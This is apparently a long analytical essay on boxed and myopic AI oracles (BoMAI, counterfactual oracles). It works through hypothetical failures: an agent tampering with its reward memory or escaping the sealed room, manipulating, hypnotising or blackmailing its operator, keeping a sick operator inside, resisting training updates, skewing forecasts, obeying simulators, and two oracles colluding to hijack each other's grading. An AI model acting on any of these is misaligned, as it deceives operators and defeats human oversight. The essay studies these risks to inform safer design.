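They address this by making the stored-reward model improbable from the start. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols in cells along a tape. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes its predicted replies and rewards on a third. It has two more tapes for working memory, one with ℓ cells and one with no limit. It alternates between two phases.

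| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading BoMAI's next action | Allowed | Ends this phase |
| Writing predicted replies and rewards | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Using the tape with ℓ cells | Allowed | Allowed |
| Moving along the unlimited tape | Not allowed | Allowed |

During an episode, a good model has to keep track of only the room, and a finite tape is enough for this because the room has finitely many possible states. The model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, then work out what happened there when it has unlimited memory. The stored-reward model can't wait, because it must write down the rewards for episode i during the episode. Those rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, so the model has to simulate the outside world on the short tape.

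Cohen and colleagues therefore make the prior probability of a model proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

Suppose the typed-reward model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,010. The penalty makes the stored-reward model 1,024 times less probable than the typed-reward model if β = 1/2, and ten billion times less probable if β = 1/10. The typed-reward model keeps this advantage as long as the two models make the same predictions.

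The prior also depends on the machine itself, and that part might favour the wrong model. If the stored-reward machine were a million times more probable for other reasons, β = 1/2 would not outweigh this, but β = 1/10 would.

### What makes a world-model benign

To prove anything, Cohen and colleagues need a precise term for the models they want BoMAI to use. They first match each model with something real, because they can't directly require that a model's rewards not result from outside events. A model's output is a calculation, and no real-world event causes it in the relevant sense.

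A feature is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world, such as the number the operator has just typed. A world-model models a feature if, whatever BoMAI does, the model's predicted rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's real values. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in the world. A model is benign if it models a feature whose value in episode i doesn't result from any outside event caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode.

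| Feature that the model's rewards match | Benign? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The number the operator types during the episode | Yes | The effects of this episode's actions have not left the room |
| Tuesday's typed number, which is higher because Monday's advice worked | Yes | The outside event results from an earlier episode's actions |
| The number in a memory cell a year later | No | It can depend on what BoMAI persuades the operator to do outside |
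| The closing price, if the room is not sealed and traders can see the forecast | No | The forecast can move the market outside |

A model that matches no recognisable feature at all is not benign either.

The definition of a benign model restricts what the reward depends on, but not what BoMAI's actions lead to. Suppose that in some model, BoMAI earns a reward of 1 by displaying a certain sentence. The text on the screen is a feature of the room, so the model can be benign even if the sentence would do great damage once the operator repeated it outside.

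A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described how a world-model that contained its own goal-directed reasoning might exploit this freedom. It would predict correctly whenever the mentor acted, but for BoMAI's other options it would predict zero reward unless the action served the model's own goals. BoMAI would then choose an action that served those goals, and the model would never make a visible mistake. Cohen replied that a model that selected actions for their outside effects would need extra computation, and an assumption in that draft ruled out such models. With the published prior, the corresponding reply is that the selection would need extra memory.

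### From the assumption to the theorem

That reply depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a world-model that describes the true environment perfectly. Call another model ε-accurate if, given how BoMAI actually acts, its probabilities for all future events differ from the true ones by at most ε. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ during an episode. The rationale is that simulating the room and part of the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

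Lemma 1 shows that a small β eventually keeps BoMAI from using models that need more memory than μ. The proof combines all of these larger models into one. The combined model will sometimes predict the data better than μ by luck, but the probability that it does so by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c. So if μ's prior weight is more than c times the combined model's, the probability that the combined model's posterior weight exceeds μ's infinitely often is also at most 1/c.

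A short calculation shows how β produces that advantage. Suppose μ uses ℓ cells, and its machine has a share s of the part of the prior that doesn't depend on tape length. The prior weight of μ is then proportional to s × β^ℓ, and the combined weight of all models with longer tapes is proportional to

β^(ℓ+1) + β^(ℓ+2) + … = β^(ℓ+1)/(1 − β).

The advantage of μ is the ratio s(1 − β)/β. With s = 1/1,000 and β = 1/100,000, this is about 100, so the probability that the larger models keep recurring is at most about 1%. This probability approaches zero as β does.

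Theorem 5 combines the lemma with the assumption:

1. From some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model is ε-accurate, by an earlier result of Hutter's about this kind of learning.
2. From some episode onwards, its most probable model uses no more memory than μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.
3. Any ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ.

After both of these episodes, a most probable model that wasn't benign would have to use both more memory than μ and no more memory than μ, which is impossible. So, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, there is an episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model.

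The theorem does not provide a value for β. A complete description of the real world would probably have a minuscule share of the prior. If s were 10^−300, the 1% guarantee would need a β of about 10^−302. Such a strict penalty also slows learning, because BoMAI adopts a model with one extra cell only when the data favour it by a factor of 1/β, other things being equal. With β small enough to be safe, the agent might learn nothing useful for an extremely long time.

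### How strong is the guarantee?

The theorem describes BoMAI's eventual behavior and doesn't limit how many episodes come first. In the discussion of the earlier draft, Paul Christiano argued that a result of this kind hardly needs a special prior. If BoMAI acts on a plan to corrupt its memory, the typed-reward and stored-reward models predict different results, and the wrong one loses probability, so BoMAI can act on such plans only a finite number of times. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof in which safety doesn't depend on trying dangerous actions and seeing them fail. This is a good reason to prefer the special prior, but the theorem would still hold for an agent that tried to escape a thousand times before it stopped.

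Christiano's argument also works only if the attempts fail. If one succeeded, BoMAI would read the altered number as part of its history, and the stored-reward model would become more probable. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and remark that all results in computer science rely on this assumption. It is harmless for most results, but here the danger is that the agent will arrange for someone to tamper with the computer, so the assumption excludes some of the events that the theorem is meant to make unlikely. Even an innocent correction could do harm. If an operator types 0.1 by mistake and a technician changes the stored number to 1 the next day, BoMAI has evidence that rewards are whatever the memory later holds.

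Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, even before the guarantee applies, BoMAI will soon notice that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The mentor can make sure of this by opening the door early in some episodes. BoMAI should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible if the agent takes the zeros to mean that reward ends when the door opens. But the stored-reward model predicts the same zeros, because the memory cells hold 0 unless somebody changes them later, so the experience meant to teach BoMAI its limits fits both models equally well.

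The Space Requirements Assumption has some empirical support but no proof. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues look at programs on a public leaderboard for standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each of ten tasks, they take the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. They use the width of its widest layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. The widths were 8 to 24 for the tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24 variables.

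The trend is in the right direction, but those last two tasks have the same number of variables and differ by a factor of four in width, so difficulty clearly matters as well as size. These networks also choose actions, which a network can do well without fully modelling its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be much closer to their assumption, but they found no existing data of that kind.

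A more specific reason to doubt the assumption is that the tape of μ has to be long enough to predict the room correctly whatever BoMAI does, while a rival has to be accurate only about the actions that BoMAI and its mentor actually take. The rival might save memory on all the other actions and use it for a rough simulation of the outside world. A commenter made a similar point about the earlier draft, which penalised computing time instead of memory. Cohen replied that only the computation for actions actually taken counted towards the penalty. That reply doesn't work for memory, because a tape has the same length ℓ whichever actions BoMAI takes.

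BoMAI's habit of planning with a single model gives it some protection. Suppose the stored-reward model has a probability of 1%, and a slightly manipulative answer would cost BoMAI 0.01 points if the typed-reward model is true but gain it 4 points if the stored-reward model is true. An agent that averaged over the two would expect to gain

0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

and would give the manipulative answer. BoMAI ignores the less probable model completely, so it doesn't.

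*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that planning with only the most probable model might also spare an agent from uncertainty about where or when it is running. A reader objected that this helps only if the troublesome possibility is the less probable one. If the most probable model places BoMAI inside a simulation, BoMAI acts as if it were certain of that. BoMAI also compares models individually, so it could choose a non-simulation model even if simulations had most of the total probability spread over many models, or choose a simulation model with only a small share.

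### Incentives inside the room

Even with a perfectly benign model, BoMAI has reasons to influence the operator. One is the rule that the remaining steps earn zero when the door opens. Wei Dai, commenting on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Suppose they do, and the episode has ten steps. If BoMAI says yes, it might receive 1 for a good answer, but the operator then leaves for hospital and the other nine steps earn nothing. If it says no and receives an average of 0.6 per step, it earns 6. The rule therefore gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside, even when this endangers the operator's health. The time limit restricts how long BoMAI can benefit, but an operator who needs a doctor within the hour could still be harmed.

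The causal argument works with any fixed reward for the remaining steps, not only zero, because a fixed reward can't depend on what happens outside. But if that reward were 1, BoMAI would try to drive the operator out immediately. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so BoMAI never gains from having the door open early, though this also means it often gains from keeping the door shut.

Wei Dai proposed that the operator should instead enter one total reward for the episode, at any time. Cohen agreed that this could work and that entering the reward could end the episode. The operator with the symptoms could then type 1 and leave. BoMAI would still have an incentive to keep the operator there until the reward was entered, but not to prolong the conversation afterward. Wei Dai also suggested letting the operator enter several numbers and counting only the last. This would partly restore the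 problem, because BoMAI would gain from further talk whenever it predicted that the operator would raise the score. The Monday oracle already receives a single reward for a single answer.

BoMAI could also manipulate the operator. Wei Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, with long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI would earn the most reward through hypnosis or something like it, such as persuading the operator to adopt a world view that calls for generosity towards BoMAI. The operator might then spread that world view outside, although BoMAI would have no incentive to make this happen. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would not be aiming for one, and suggested that a second person watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and be able to end the episode. Wei Dai worried that repeatedly blocking one form of manipulation and trying again would increase the chance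 of running into a disastrous one. This is a fair concern, since each new attempt exposes another operator to a persuasive system whose side effects nobody has checked.

Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as a more serious possibility than simple deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. That works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat, but an operator who has been following BoMAI's technical advice for weeks might not know.

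Another participant in the online discussion thought that safety came mainly from the operator's weakness. On this view, as long as manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get full reward, BoMAI will not try anything harder, such as breaking out of the room. A stubborn operator makes breaking out more attractive. Cohen disagreed, because if the room is secure, BoMAI has nothing to gain outside it, however stubborn the operator is. The two positions differ only on whether the room is secure. If it has a flaw that BoMAI could exploit during the episode, making the operator harder to fool could make the setup more dangerous.

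### What the 2021 version adds

The journal version of 2021 closes a gap in the prior. A Turing machine can store information in its internal state as well as on its tapes, and a penalty of β^ℓ does not count that storage. A stored-reward model could therefore have moved part of its simulation of the outside world into its internal states and avoided some of the penalty. Cohen and colleagues now define the space that a machine uses as

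Space = ℓ + log₂ S,

where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the number of states counts as one more cell, so a machine with 1,024 states pays for ten extra cells.

They also write out the full prior, which is proportional to β^Space / (S² × N), where N is the number of machines that have S states. They prove that this prior has finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, as the theorems about its performance require. The probability that BoMAI calls on its mentor depends on how much it expects to learn, and it falls towards zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. The safety theorem has the same form as before and still depends on the Space Requirements Assumption.

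Two new variants aim for answers that are correct as well as convincing. In one, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Without the room, either agent could gain by taking control of the outside world and settling the debate in its own favour.

In the other variant, the operator gives no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and types a probability p that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the operator raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and the event happens, the score rises from −0.69 to −0.11. BoMAI therefore scores well by telling the operator things that improve these predictions.

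The event may happen long after the door opens, so the episode can end before this score is settled. Cohen and colleagues address this by restricting BoMAI's beliefs. It predicts the record of which events happened as a sequence that its actions don't affect, so it has no incentive to cause an event or falsify the record. This resembles Wei Dai's proposal that an oracle should treat the correct answer as beyond its influence. The restricted version would suit a market forecast better than the original BoMAI would. The belief can be false, since an operator who leaves the room and trades on BoMAI's advice may well move the price. BoMAI would then have affected the event, but it would not have chosen its advice in order to do so.

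## Which copies and simulations count as this episode?

BoMAI's objective labels every reward with its episode number, but a trained oracle has no such label. If three machines run the same oracle on the same question, each run may aim at "the reward of this episode". That phrase is an indexical, like "I", "here" and "now", which means that what it refers to depends on who uses it, where and when. The three runs can therefore aim at three different rewards, even though the same words describe each aim.

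Replacing "this" with a name changes the aim. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he straightened his own sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not explain why he straightened it, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Similarly, an oracle that wants machine 3 to record a high number can't act on that desire without some belief about which machine its answer comes from.

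Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world, except that neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argues that desires can also be about which individual one is. A man lost in a library may know that some lost readers find their way out and others don't. He wants to be one of those who do, and no desire about the world as a whole captures this. Similarly, for an oracle that wants reward for its own run, a Monday on which machine 1 records a 1 and machine 2 records a 0 is good or bad depending on which machine it is running on.

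### Four ways to count copies

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that identical agents can have conflicting preferences, like two nationalists who each put "my country" first but live in different countries. He distinguishes selfish copies from copies that care about everyone's total or average wellbeing. The Monday oracle could likewise count reward in several ways. Suppose that all three of its runs give the same answer, and that it has three answers to choose from:

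- A plain forecast earns each run 0.6.
- A vague forecast earns each run 0.5, but it leads the operators to ask the same question seven more times, making ten runs in all.
- A flattering forecast earns each run 0.4, but a delighted reader then has the oracle answer 100 easy questions on Tuesday, worth 0.9 each. Otherwise Tuesday brings three runs worth 0.6 each.

| What the oracle counts | Plain | Vague | Flattering | It chooses |
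|---|---|---|---|---|
| This physical run only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Plain |
| The sum over every run with the same input | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 | Vague |
| The average over runs it can't tell apart | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Plain |
| The sum over every run of the same weights | 3.6 | 6.8 | 91.2 | Flattering |

Both sums reward the oracle for getting people to run it more often. Neither sum ends at 17:00, because somebody could run Monday's question again years later. If the oracle counts every run of the same weights, it also gains by preventing the next training update, because runs after the update would not count.

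The two readings that favour the plain forecast can still lead to different choices. Suppose the grading program on one of the three machines is broken and gives a nonsense answer 1, while the other two give it 0. Nonsense then averages 1/3, so an oracle that maximizes the average score gives the plain forecast. An oracle that maximizes only its own run's score answers with nonsense if it is more than 60% confident that it is on the broken machine. The choices can differ because the average always weights the runs equally, while the second oracle weights them by how likely it thinks it is to be in each.

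### What should a run believe about which run it is?

An agent has no evidence that could distinguish two runs with the same program, memory and input. An oracle in this position can know everything about the three machines and still be unsure which one it is running on, which is called self-locating uncertainty.

Elga proposes a rule for such cases in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in his moon base, learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think himself equally likely to be either one, and should therefore surrender. His childhood memories don't help him tell which one he is, because the duplicate seems to remember the same childhood.

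Elga's rule, Indifference, gives equal probability to all subjectively indistinguishable positions within one possible world. The positions can be at different times, so a man who wakes in a car boot at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first time, should give each hour a probability of one half. But the rule does not apply across worlds. Elga thinks it absurd to consider yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person merely because both would feel the same.

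Elga tries to prove the rule with a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. While a man called Al sleeps, experimenters duplicate him and toss the coin. They let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin. This claim and two uncontroversial ones imply that if both had woken, Al should have considered himself equally likely to be either person.

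Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this argument is circular. Let a be the probability that Al would give to being Al if both had woken. When he learns that only one of them woke, the probability of heads becomes

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This equals 10% if a is one half. If a is 0.9, it is 50%, since a man who is fairly sure he is Al has good reason to think the coin landed heads. So Elga's claim about the coin is true only if Indifference is. Elga told them that the claim could serve as a premise because it is appealing in its own right. They don't find it appealing, but still regard equal probabilities as a reasonable default.

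Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. Azhar and colleagues explain that, in his view, a coin toss is a risk with a known probability, but Al may have no basis for assigning a precise probability to being Al, and a range might be more appropriate. An oracle that could only put its probability of being on the broken machine between 10% and 90% would have no clear reason to prefer the plain forecast to the nonsense, or the nonsense to the plain forecast.

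These objections matter because a valid proof would have let designers predict what any sufficiently rational oracle believes about its location. Without one, those beliefs depend partly on the assumptions the oracle starts with or picks up in training.

Indifference also leaves open how to compare worlds with different numbers of runs. Suppose the operators toss a fair coin and run the oracle on Monday's question once if it lands heads, or twice if it lands tails, clearing its memory between runs. Armstrong describes two competing rules for the equivalent problem of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes either once or twice without remembering any earlier waking. Under the self-sampling assumption, heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails runs share the other half. Under the self-indication assumption, which in effect gives a world more weight the more runs it contains, all three possible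 runs are equally likely, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

### The button after step 1,000

An agent that cares only about the present can act as if it cared about the future when it is uncertain about its location. *Open Problems with Myopia* shows this with a variant of the button that gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode. In the variant, each step has its own agent, which cares only about its own reward and can't see the step number. Pressing the button still gives that agent 1 point, but every agent after step 1,000 loses 10.

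Let p be the probability that the agent gives to being after step 1,000. If it is at an earlier step, pressing earns it 1. If it is at a later one, pressing earns it 1 − 10 = −9. The expected reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p,

compared with 0 for leaving the button alone. The agent therefore refrains if p is above 10%. It is still maximising only its own reward, but it can't rule out being one of the agents that pay.

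An agent that gives equal probability to every step reaches this threshold with few steps beyond 1,000. If it knows there will be T steps, p = (T − 1,000)/T, which first exceeds 10% at T = 1,112. If T is uncertain, p depends on which of the two assumptions the agent uses. Suppose the agent would ordinarily give a 95% chance to 1,000 steps and a 5% chance to a million. Under self-sampling, p is about 5%, so the agent presses. Under self-indication, the longer world gets more weight because it contains many more agents, so p is about 98% and the agent refrains.

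The calculation assumes that a late agent loses 10 points by pressing. If pressing harmed only agents at later steps, an agent would refrain only if it treated its own choice as evidence of what earlier agents had done. That kind of reasoning might also let copies cooperate.

The original button test assumes that an agent that refrains must care about later episodes, but in this variant an agent might refrain only because it doesn't know when it is running. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that an agent unsure whether it is in training or deployment could behave deceptively for a similar reason. The Monday oracle has less reason to be unsure, because its question includes the date. However, if somebody starts a copy on Thursday with Monday's question, the copy also sees Monday's date.

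### Luckier copies

An agent might also try to improve its odds of scoring well by changing how many copies of it exist. In a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Ofer suggests that an oracle that cares only about its current loss might cause people to run many "luckier" copies of it, which are almost certain to score well. It would do this only to make it more likely that the current run is one of those copies.

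Suppose that an honest forecast earns the Monday oracle 0.6. It could instead send a message that earns 0 but persuades a reader to run N copies of it on Monday's input, on machines that record a 1 whatever the answer. Every copy begins in the same state as the original and makes the same choice. If the oracle gives each of the N + 1 runs equal probability, it expects

N/(N + 1)

from sending the message. One copy makes this 0.5, which is too little, but two copies make it about 0.67.

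Besides Indifference, this argument requires the oracle to treat its choice as evidence about whether it is a copy, as evidential decision theory does. If it sends the message, the copies exist and it is probably one of them, and if it doesn't, there are no copies. Under causal decision theory, the oracle considers only what its choice causes. If it is already a lucky copy, it receives 1 whatever it does, and if it is the original, it receives 0.6 less if it sends the message. Sending the message can't turn the original into a copy, so the honest forecast is better whatever probability the oracle gives to being one.

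If the message might fail, an evidential oracle's choice also depends on how it weighs worlds. Let s be the chance that the reader runs the copies. The oracle's expected reward from the message is then:

- under self-sampling: s × N/(N + 1)
- under self-indication: sN/(sN + 1)

With nine copies and an even chance of success, the expected reward is 0.45 under self-sampling and about 0.82 under self-indication, so only the second beats the honest forecast. Under self-sampling, the expected reward can never exceed s, the chance of success. Under self-indication, a message with a 1% chance of success is worth sending if it would produce more than 150 copies.

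Armstrong notes that evidential reasoning with self-sampling generally leads to the same decisions as causal reasoning with self-indication. This case is an exception because, when success is certain, the evidential oracle sends the message and the causal one doesn't.

The reader might instead copy the oracle after it has sent the message, so that the copies remember sending it. The oracle is then certain, when it chooses, that it is the original. Whether it gains depends on whether "this run" means one physical process or anything that continues its memories. Armstrong mentions a similar distinction between physical and psychological selfishness and says the two lead to different decisions.

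If the oracle's goal is the average over runs it can't tell apart, creating lucky copies raises that average directly, so the oracle has a reason to create them even without a theory of belief or evidence. Defining the episode as an average therefore makes Ofer's problem part of the oracle's goal.

Ofer acknowledges that episodic learning algorithms would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in training. The original run earns 0 instead of 0.6, and copies on somebody else's machine don't contribute to its updates. But as with the choice between one point and ten, the penalty helps only if some training episode offers this one.

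### Runs inside a simulation

Other people could create copies that influence the oracle's answers. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles* lists "benign induction" among the remaining problems. The oracle might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, or on a "Zoo Earth" that aliens have built to resemble the real one. If it also expected those in charge to change its training signal at some particular moment, it would give the answer they want, and so would the oracle on the real Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for an AI trying to please possible simulators, and discusses it as a way for designers to control an AI.

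Suppose that the real run pays 0.8 for an honest answer and 0 for some other output, X. N simulated runs with the same input pay 1 for X and 0 for honesty. If the oracle gives all N + 1 runs equal probability, its expected rewards are

honest: 0.8/(N + 1)
X: N/(N + 1).

Answering X has the higher expected reward when N, the number of simulated runs, exceeds 0.8. A single simulated run is therefore enough, since X then yields 0.5 and honesty yields 0.4. This time causal reasoning is enough to favor X, because the oracle's answer affects its own reward whichever run it is in. If all its training days looked the same in the simulation as in reality, its past rewards don't help it tell which run it is in.

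This calculation assumes that the simulations exist. Let s be the probability that they do. The oracle chooses X when its probability of being simulated exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. Under self-sampling, that probability can't exceed s, so an oracle that puts s at 10% stays honest no matter how many simulations there would be. Under self-indication, the oracle chooses X whenever sN exceeds 0.8, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million simulations is enough. An oracle that sums its reward over every run with the same input also chooses X whenever sN exceeds 0.8, under either assumption.

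*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* offers a reason someone might build these simulations. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Many of those programs would contain beings with preferences, and if they knew that the predictor was considering their world as an explanation, they could alter that world to influence the predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* imagines alien civilisations guessing what data humans will feed to a predictor, then running their own predictors on the same data followed by whatever message would help them take over. The civilisations could also use real planets, so recognising computer simulations would not be enough.

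The simulators have to reproduce the oracle's input exactly. If Monday's input contains 40 unpredictable bits, they need about a trillion guesses to be sure of including the right one. Live market data could easily contain far more. But this unpredictability protects the oracle only against simulators who don't have the input. Anyone who later obtains a record of it can run as many exact copies as their computing power allows.

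Operators could try to outnumber the simulators with test runs of their own that reward honesty and give X nothing. With M such tests that the oracle can't distinguish from the real run, X wins only if

N > 0.8 × (M + 1).

So 999 tests would counter up to 800 simulated runs. Elga foresaw this kind of contest. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of duplicate brains that would suffer if they surrendered, but his enemies could respond with thousands, and he could respond with millions. Elga was uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

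### Can designers remove the oracle's doubt?

Designers could give the oracle a prior that makes simulations improbable. But if each simulated run counts for a fraction w of a real one, X still wins when wN exceeds 0.8. If w is one billionth, for example, X wins once there are more than 800 million simulated runs. A prior against the existence of any simulations is more defensible. Elga accepts a strong bias against ordinary sceptical hypotheses, such as being the only brain in a vat, but he allows no such bias once you are confident that your present state occurs more than once.

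*Some problems with making induction benign* considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, much as BoMAI's prior penalises memory. It argues that the penalty probably wouldn't work, because a hypothesis could estimate how likely Earth is to be in a zoo without simulating the aliens. A reader objected that the hypothesis would still have to simulate them to determine what they wanted the predictor to see. This is a good objection if the aliens' wishes are hard to infer, but it takes little computation to infer that they want the oracle's operators to release it.

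Another approach gives each run a weight according to how much of the universe its output affects, so that an oracle advising a real civilisation counts for more than one in a zoo. According to the essay, this is also unlikely to work, because designers would first have to know which parts of the universe matter, and aliens could exploit any mistake. A reader replied that an agent with the right values wouldn't need separate weights, because it would act as if it were on the real Earth if it could do much more good there than in a simulation. An episode-bounded oracle can't use this reasoning, because it doesn't care what its answer does to the world. A reward of 1 in a simulation is worth as much to it as a reward of 1 in reality, so limiting its concern to its own reward makes it easier for simulators to influence.

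*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes agents that always think they know who they are. One reader pointed out that such an agent could be certain it was in a simulation. Designers would have to instil the specific belief that it is on an original planet, where no outside intelligence arranged the humans who built it, and the reader doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. A later commenter thought that current training at most weakly favours agents that ignore possible simulators, because the simulators' incentives probably match the ordinary rewards during training.

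Such an agent would also have to change its beliefs about where it is as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that under the standard rule for updating probabilities, anything certain stays certain. A professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon could never come to believe that it is noon. An oracle that was certain it was Monday would still think so on Tuesday.

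An oracle that takes simulations seriously may be reasoning well. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes its author's original intuition that if a sound predictor expects simulators to interfere, people should expect it too, and it is not really an attack. The author has since partly changed position. Even if the oracle's belief is sound, it doesn't protect the operators, who want an honest forecast in the real run whatever happens elsewhere. A comment under the essay suggests that the problem may lie more in how the agent decides than in what it believes, and that the agent could refuse to do what the simulators want. Simulators who expected a refusal would have less reason to run simulations. But if nine simulated runs already exist, refusing lowers the oracle's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.08. An oracle that cares only about this run would refuse only if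 it followed a general policy rather than choosing based on the reward it now expects.

The oracle's doubts would stop mattering if its goal referred to a particular machine and date. An oracle that wanted machine 3 in the operators' building to record a high number on this Monday would gain nothing from luckier copies elsewhere. It would also have no reason to output X, because if it were in a simulation, its answer wouldn't affect the real machine 3. But the simulation also contains a "machine 3", so designers would have to ensure that the oracle's concept referred to the real one. Training is also unlikely to produce such a goal. Across two hundred training days on several machines, a desire for high reward on machine 3 on one particular Monday would help in at most one run. A desire for "the reward of this run" would help in every run, so training is much more likely to reinforce this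 indexical goal.

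## Can separate episodes cooperate when each cares only about itself?

Suppose the designers have solved every problem described so far. In each episode, the oracle cares only about that episode's reward, knows which episode it is in, and can't tamper with the register or the clock. It might still help other episodes, because if it expects the oracle to reason the same way in those episodes, it may treat its own choice as a guide to the choices made there.

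The button example shows how. Pressing gives 1 point now and takes away 10 in the next episode, so each run's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| This run refrains | 0 | −10 |
| This run presses | 1 | −9 |

Pressing is better by 1 in either column. But if every run makes the same choice, each gets −9 by pressing or 0 by refraining. A run that expects to choose as its predecessor did therefore does 9 points better by refraining. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as a deal in which each run refrains if and only if the one before it did. The runs exchange no messages and don't care about each other's rewards. This is superrational cooperation, in which agents cooperate because those that reason alike will probably choose alike.

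Whether a run accepts the deal depends on its decision theory:

- Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so the run presses.
- Evidential decision theory also counts what an action is evidence of, so the run refrains if its choice is good enough evidence about its predecessor's.
- Functional decision theory picks the best output for its decision procedure, given that every run of that procedure will produce the same output, so the run refrains.

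An evidential run can refrain even if its choice is only weak evidence of what another run chooses. If two successive runs make the same choice with probability q, its expected payoff is −10(1 − q) from refraining and 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains whenever q is above 0.55.

However, the deal can fail if the runs know too much. An evidential run that can look up what its predecessor did will press, because its own choice then gives it no further evidence about what that predecessor did. Numbering the episodes can have the same effect. The first run has no predecessor to benefit from, so it presses. The second run can work this out, so it presses too, and so does every later run, by the same reasoning. But if a run doesn't know its position and expects all the runs to choose alike, it gains by refraining unless it is at least 90% sure that it is the first.

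The same reasoning could lead the Monday oracle to manipulate the market. Suppose an honest forecast earns 0.6, while a slightly distorted one lowers today's score by 0.05 but raises the next run's score by 0.2 by making the next day's market easier to predict. If every run distorts its forecast, each earns 0.75. Rubi and Johannes warn that such reasoning can cancel the benefits of making an oracle myopic, and they think this is especially likely if the oracle expects further questions before the first one resolves. An afternoon run could then issue a forecast that pushes traders towards the company the morning run named. As with the oracle that maximises its total accuracy, training on historical questions would not reveal the problem.

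### Deferring to an earlier run

A run might also make a sacrifice for an earlier run that has already made its choices. In the standard thought experiment, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, you gain nothing by paying, but people disposed to pay do better on average.

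*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts this to episodes by giving the agent two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the current run 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the current run and gives the previous run 10. A run that compares only its own rewards presses STOP. But its predecessor benefits from having a successor only if that successor would press DEFERENCE. The current run might therefore suspect that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. The predecessor could also predict its successor's choice by reasoning, without running a simulation.

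The numbers alone don't give the run enough reason to defer. If it defers and gets nothing back, it gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have had by never running. It must either value its own existence or expect its successor to defer in turn, which would bring its total to 10 − 1 = 9. A deployed system might consider whether it would exist if it didn't respect the aims of earlier versions. It could then defer to those aims whenever it would lose little by doing so.

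### Two oracles that reward each other

The deals described so far are between successive runs of one system, but separate oracles can make them too. The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose earns reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system grades it. Armstrong later pointed out that two such oracles could defeat the design together if each included in its answer a description of an AI system that would give the other the highest possible reward.

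If A's answer stays hidden and people read B's, they might build the system that B describes. That system could then take control of A's grading before A's reward is due. If people read A's answer and B's stays hidden, B benefits instead. An oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it loses nothing by including the description. In return, it gains when its own answer stays hidden and people read the other oracle's.

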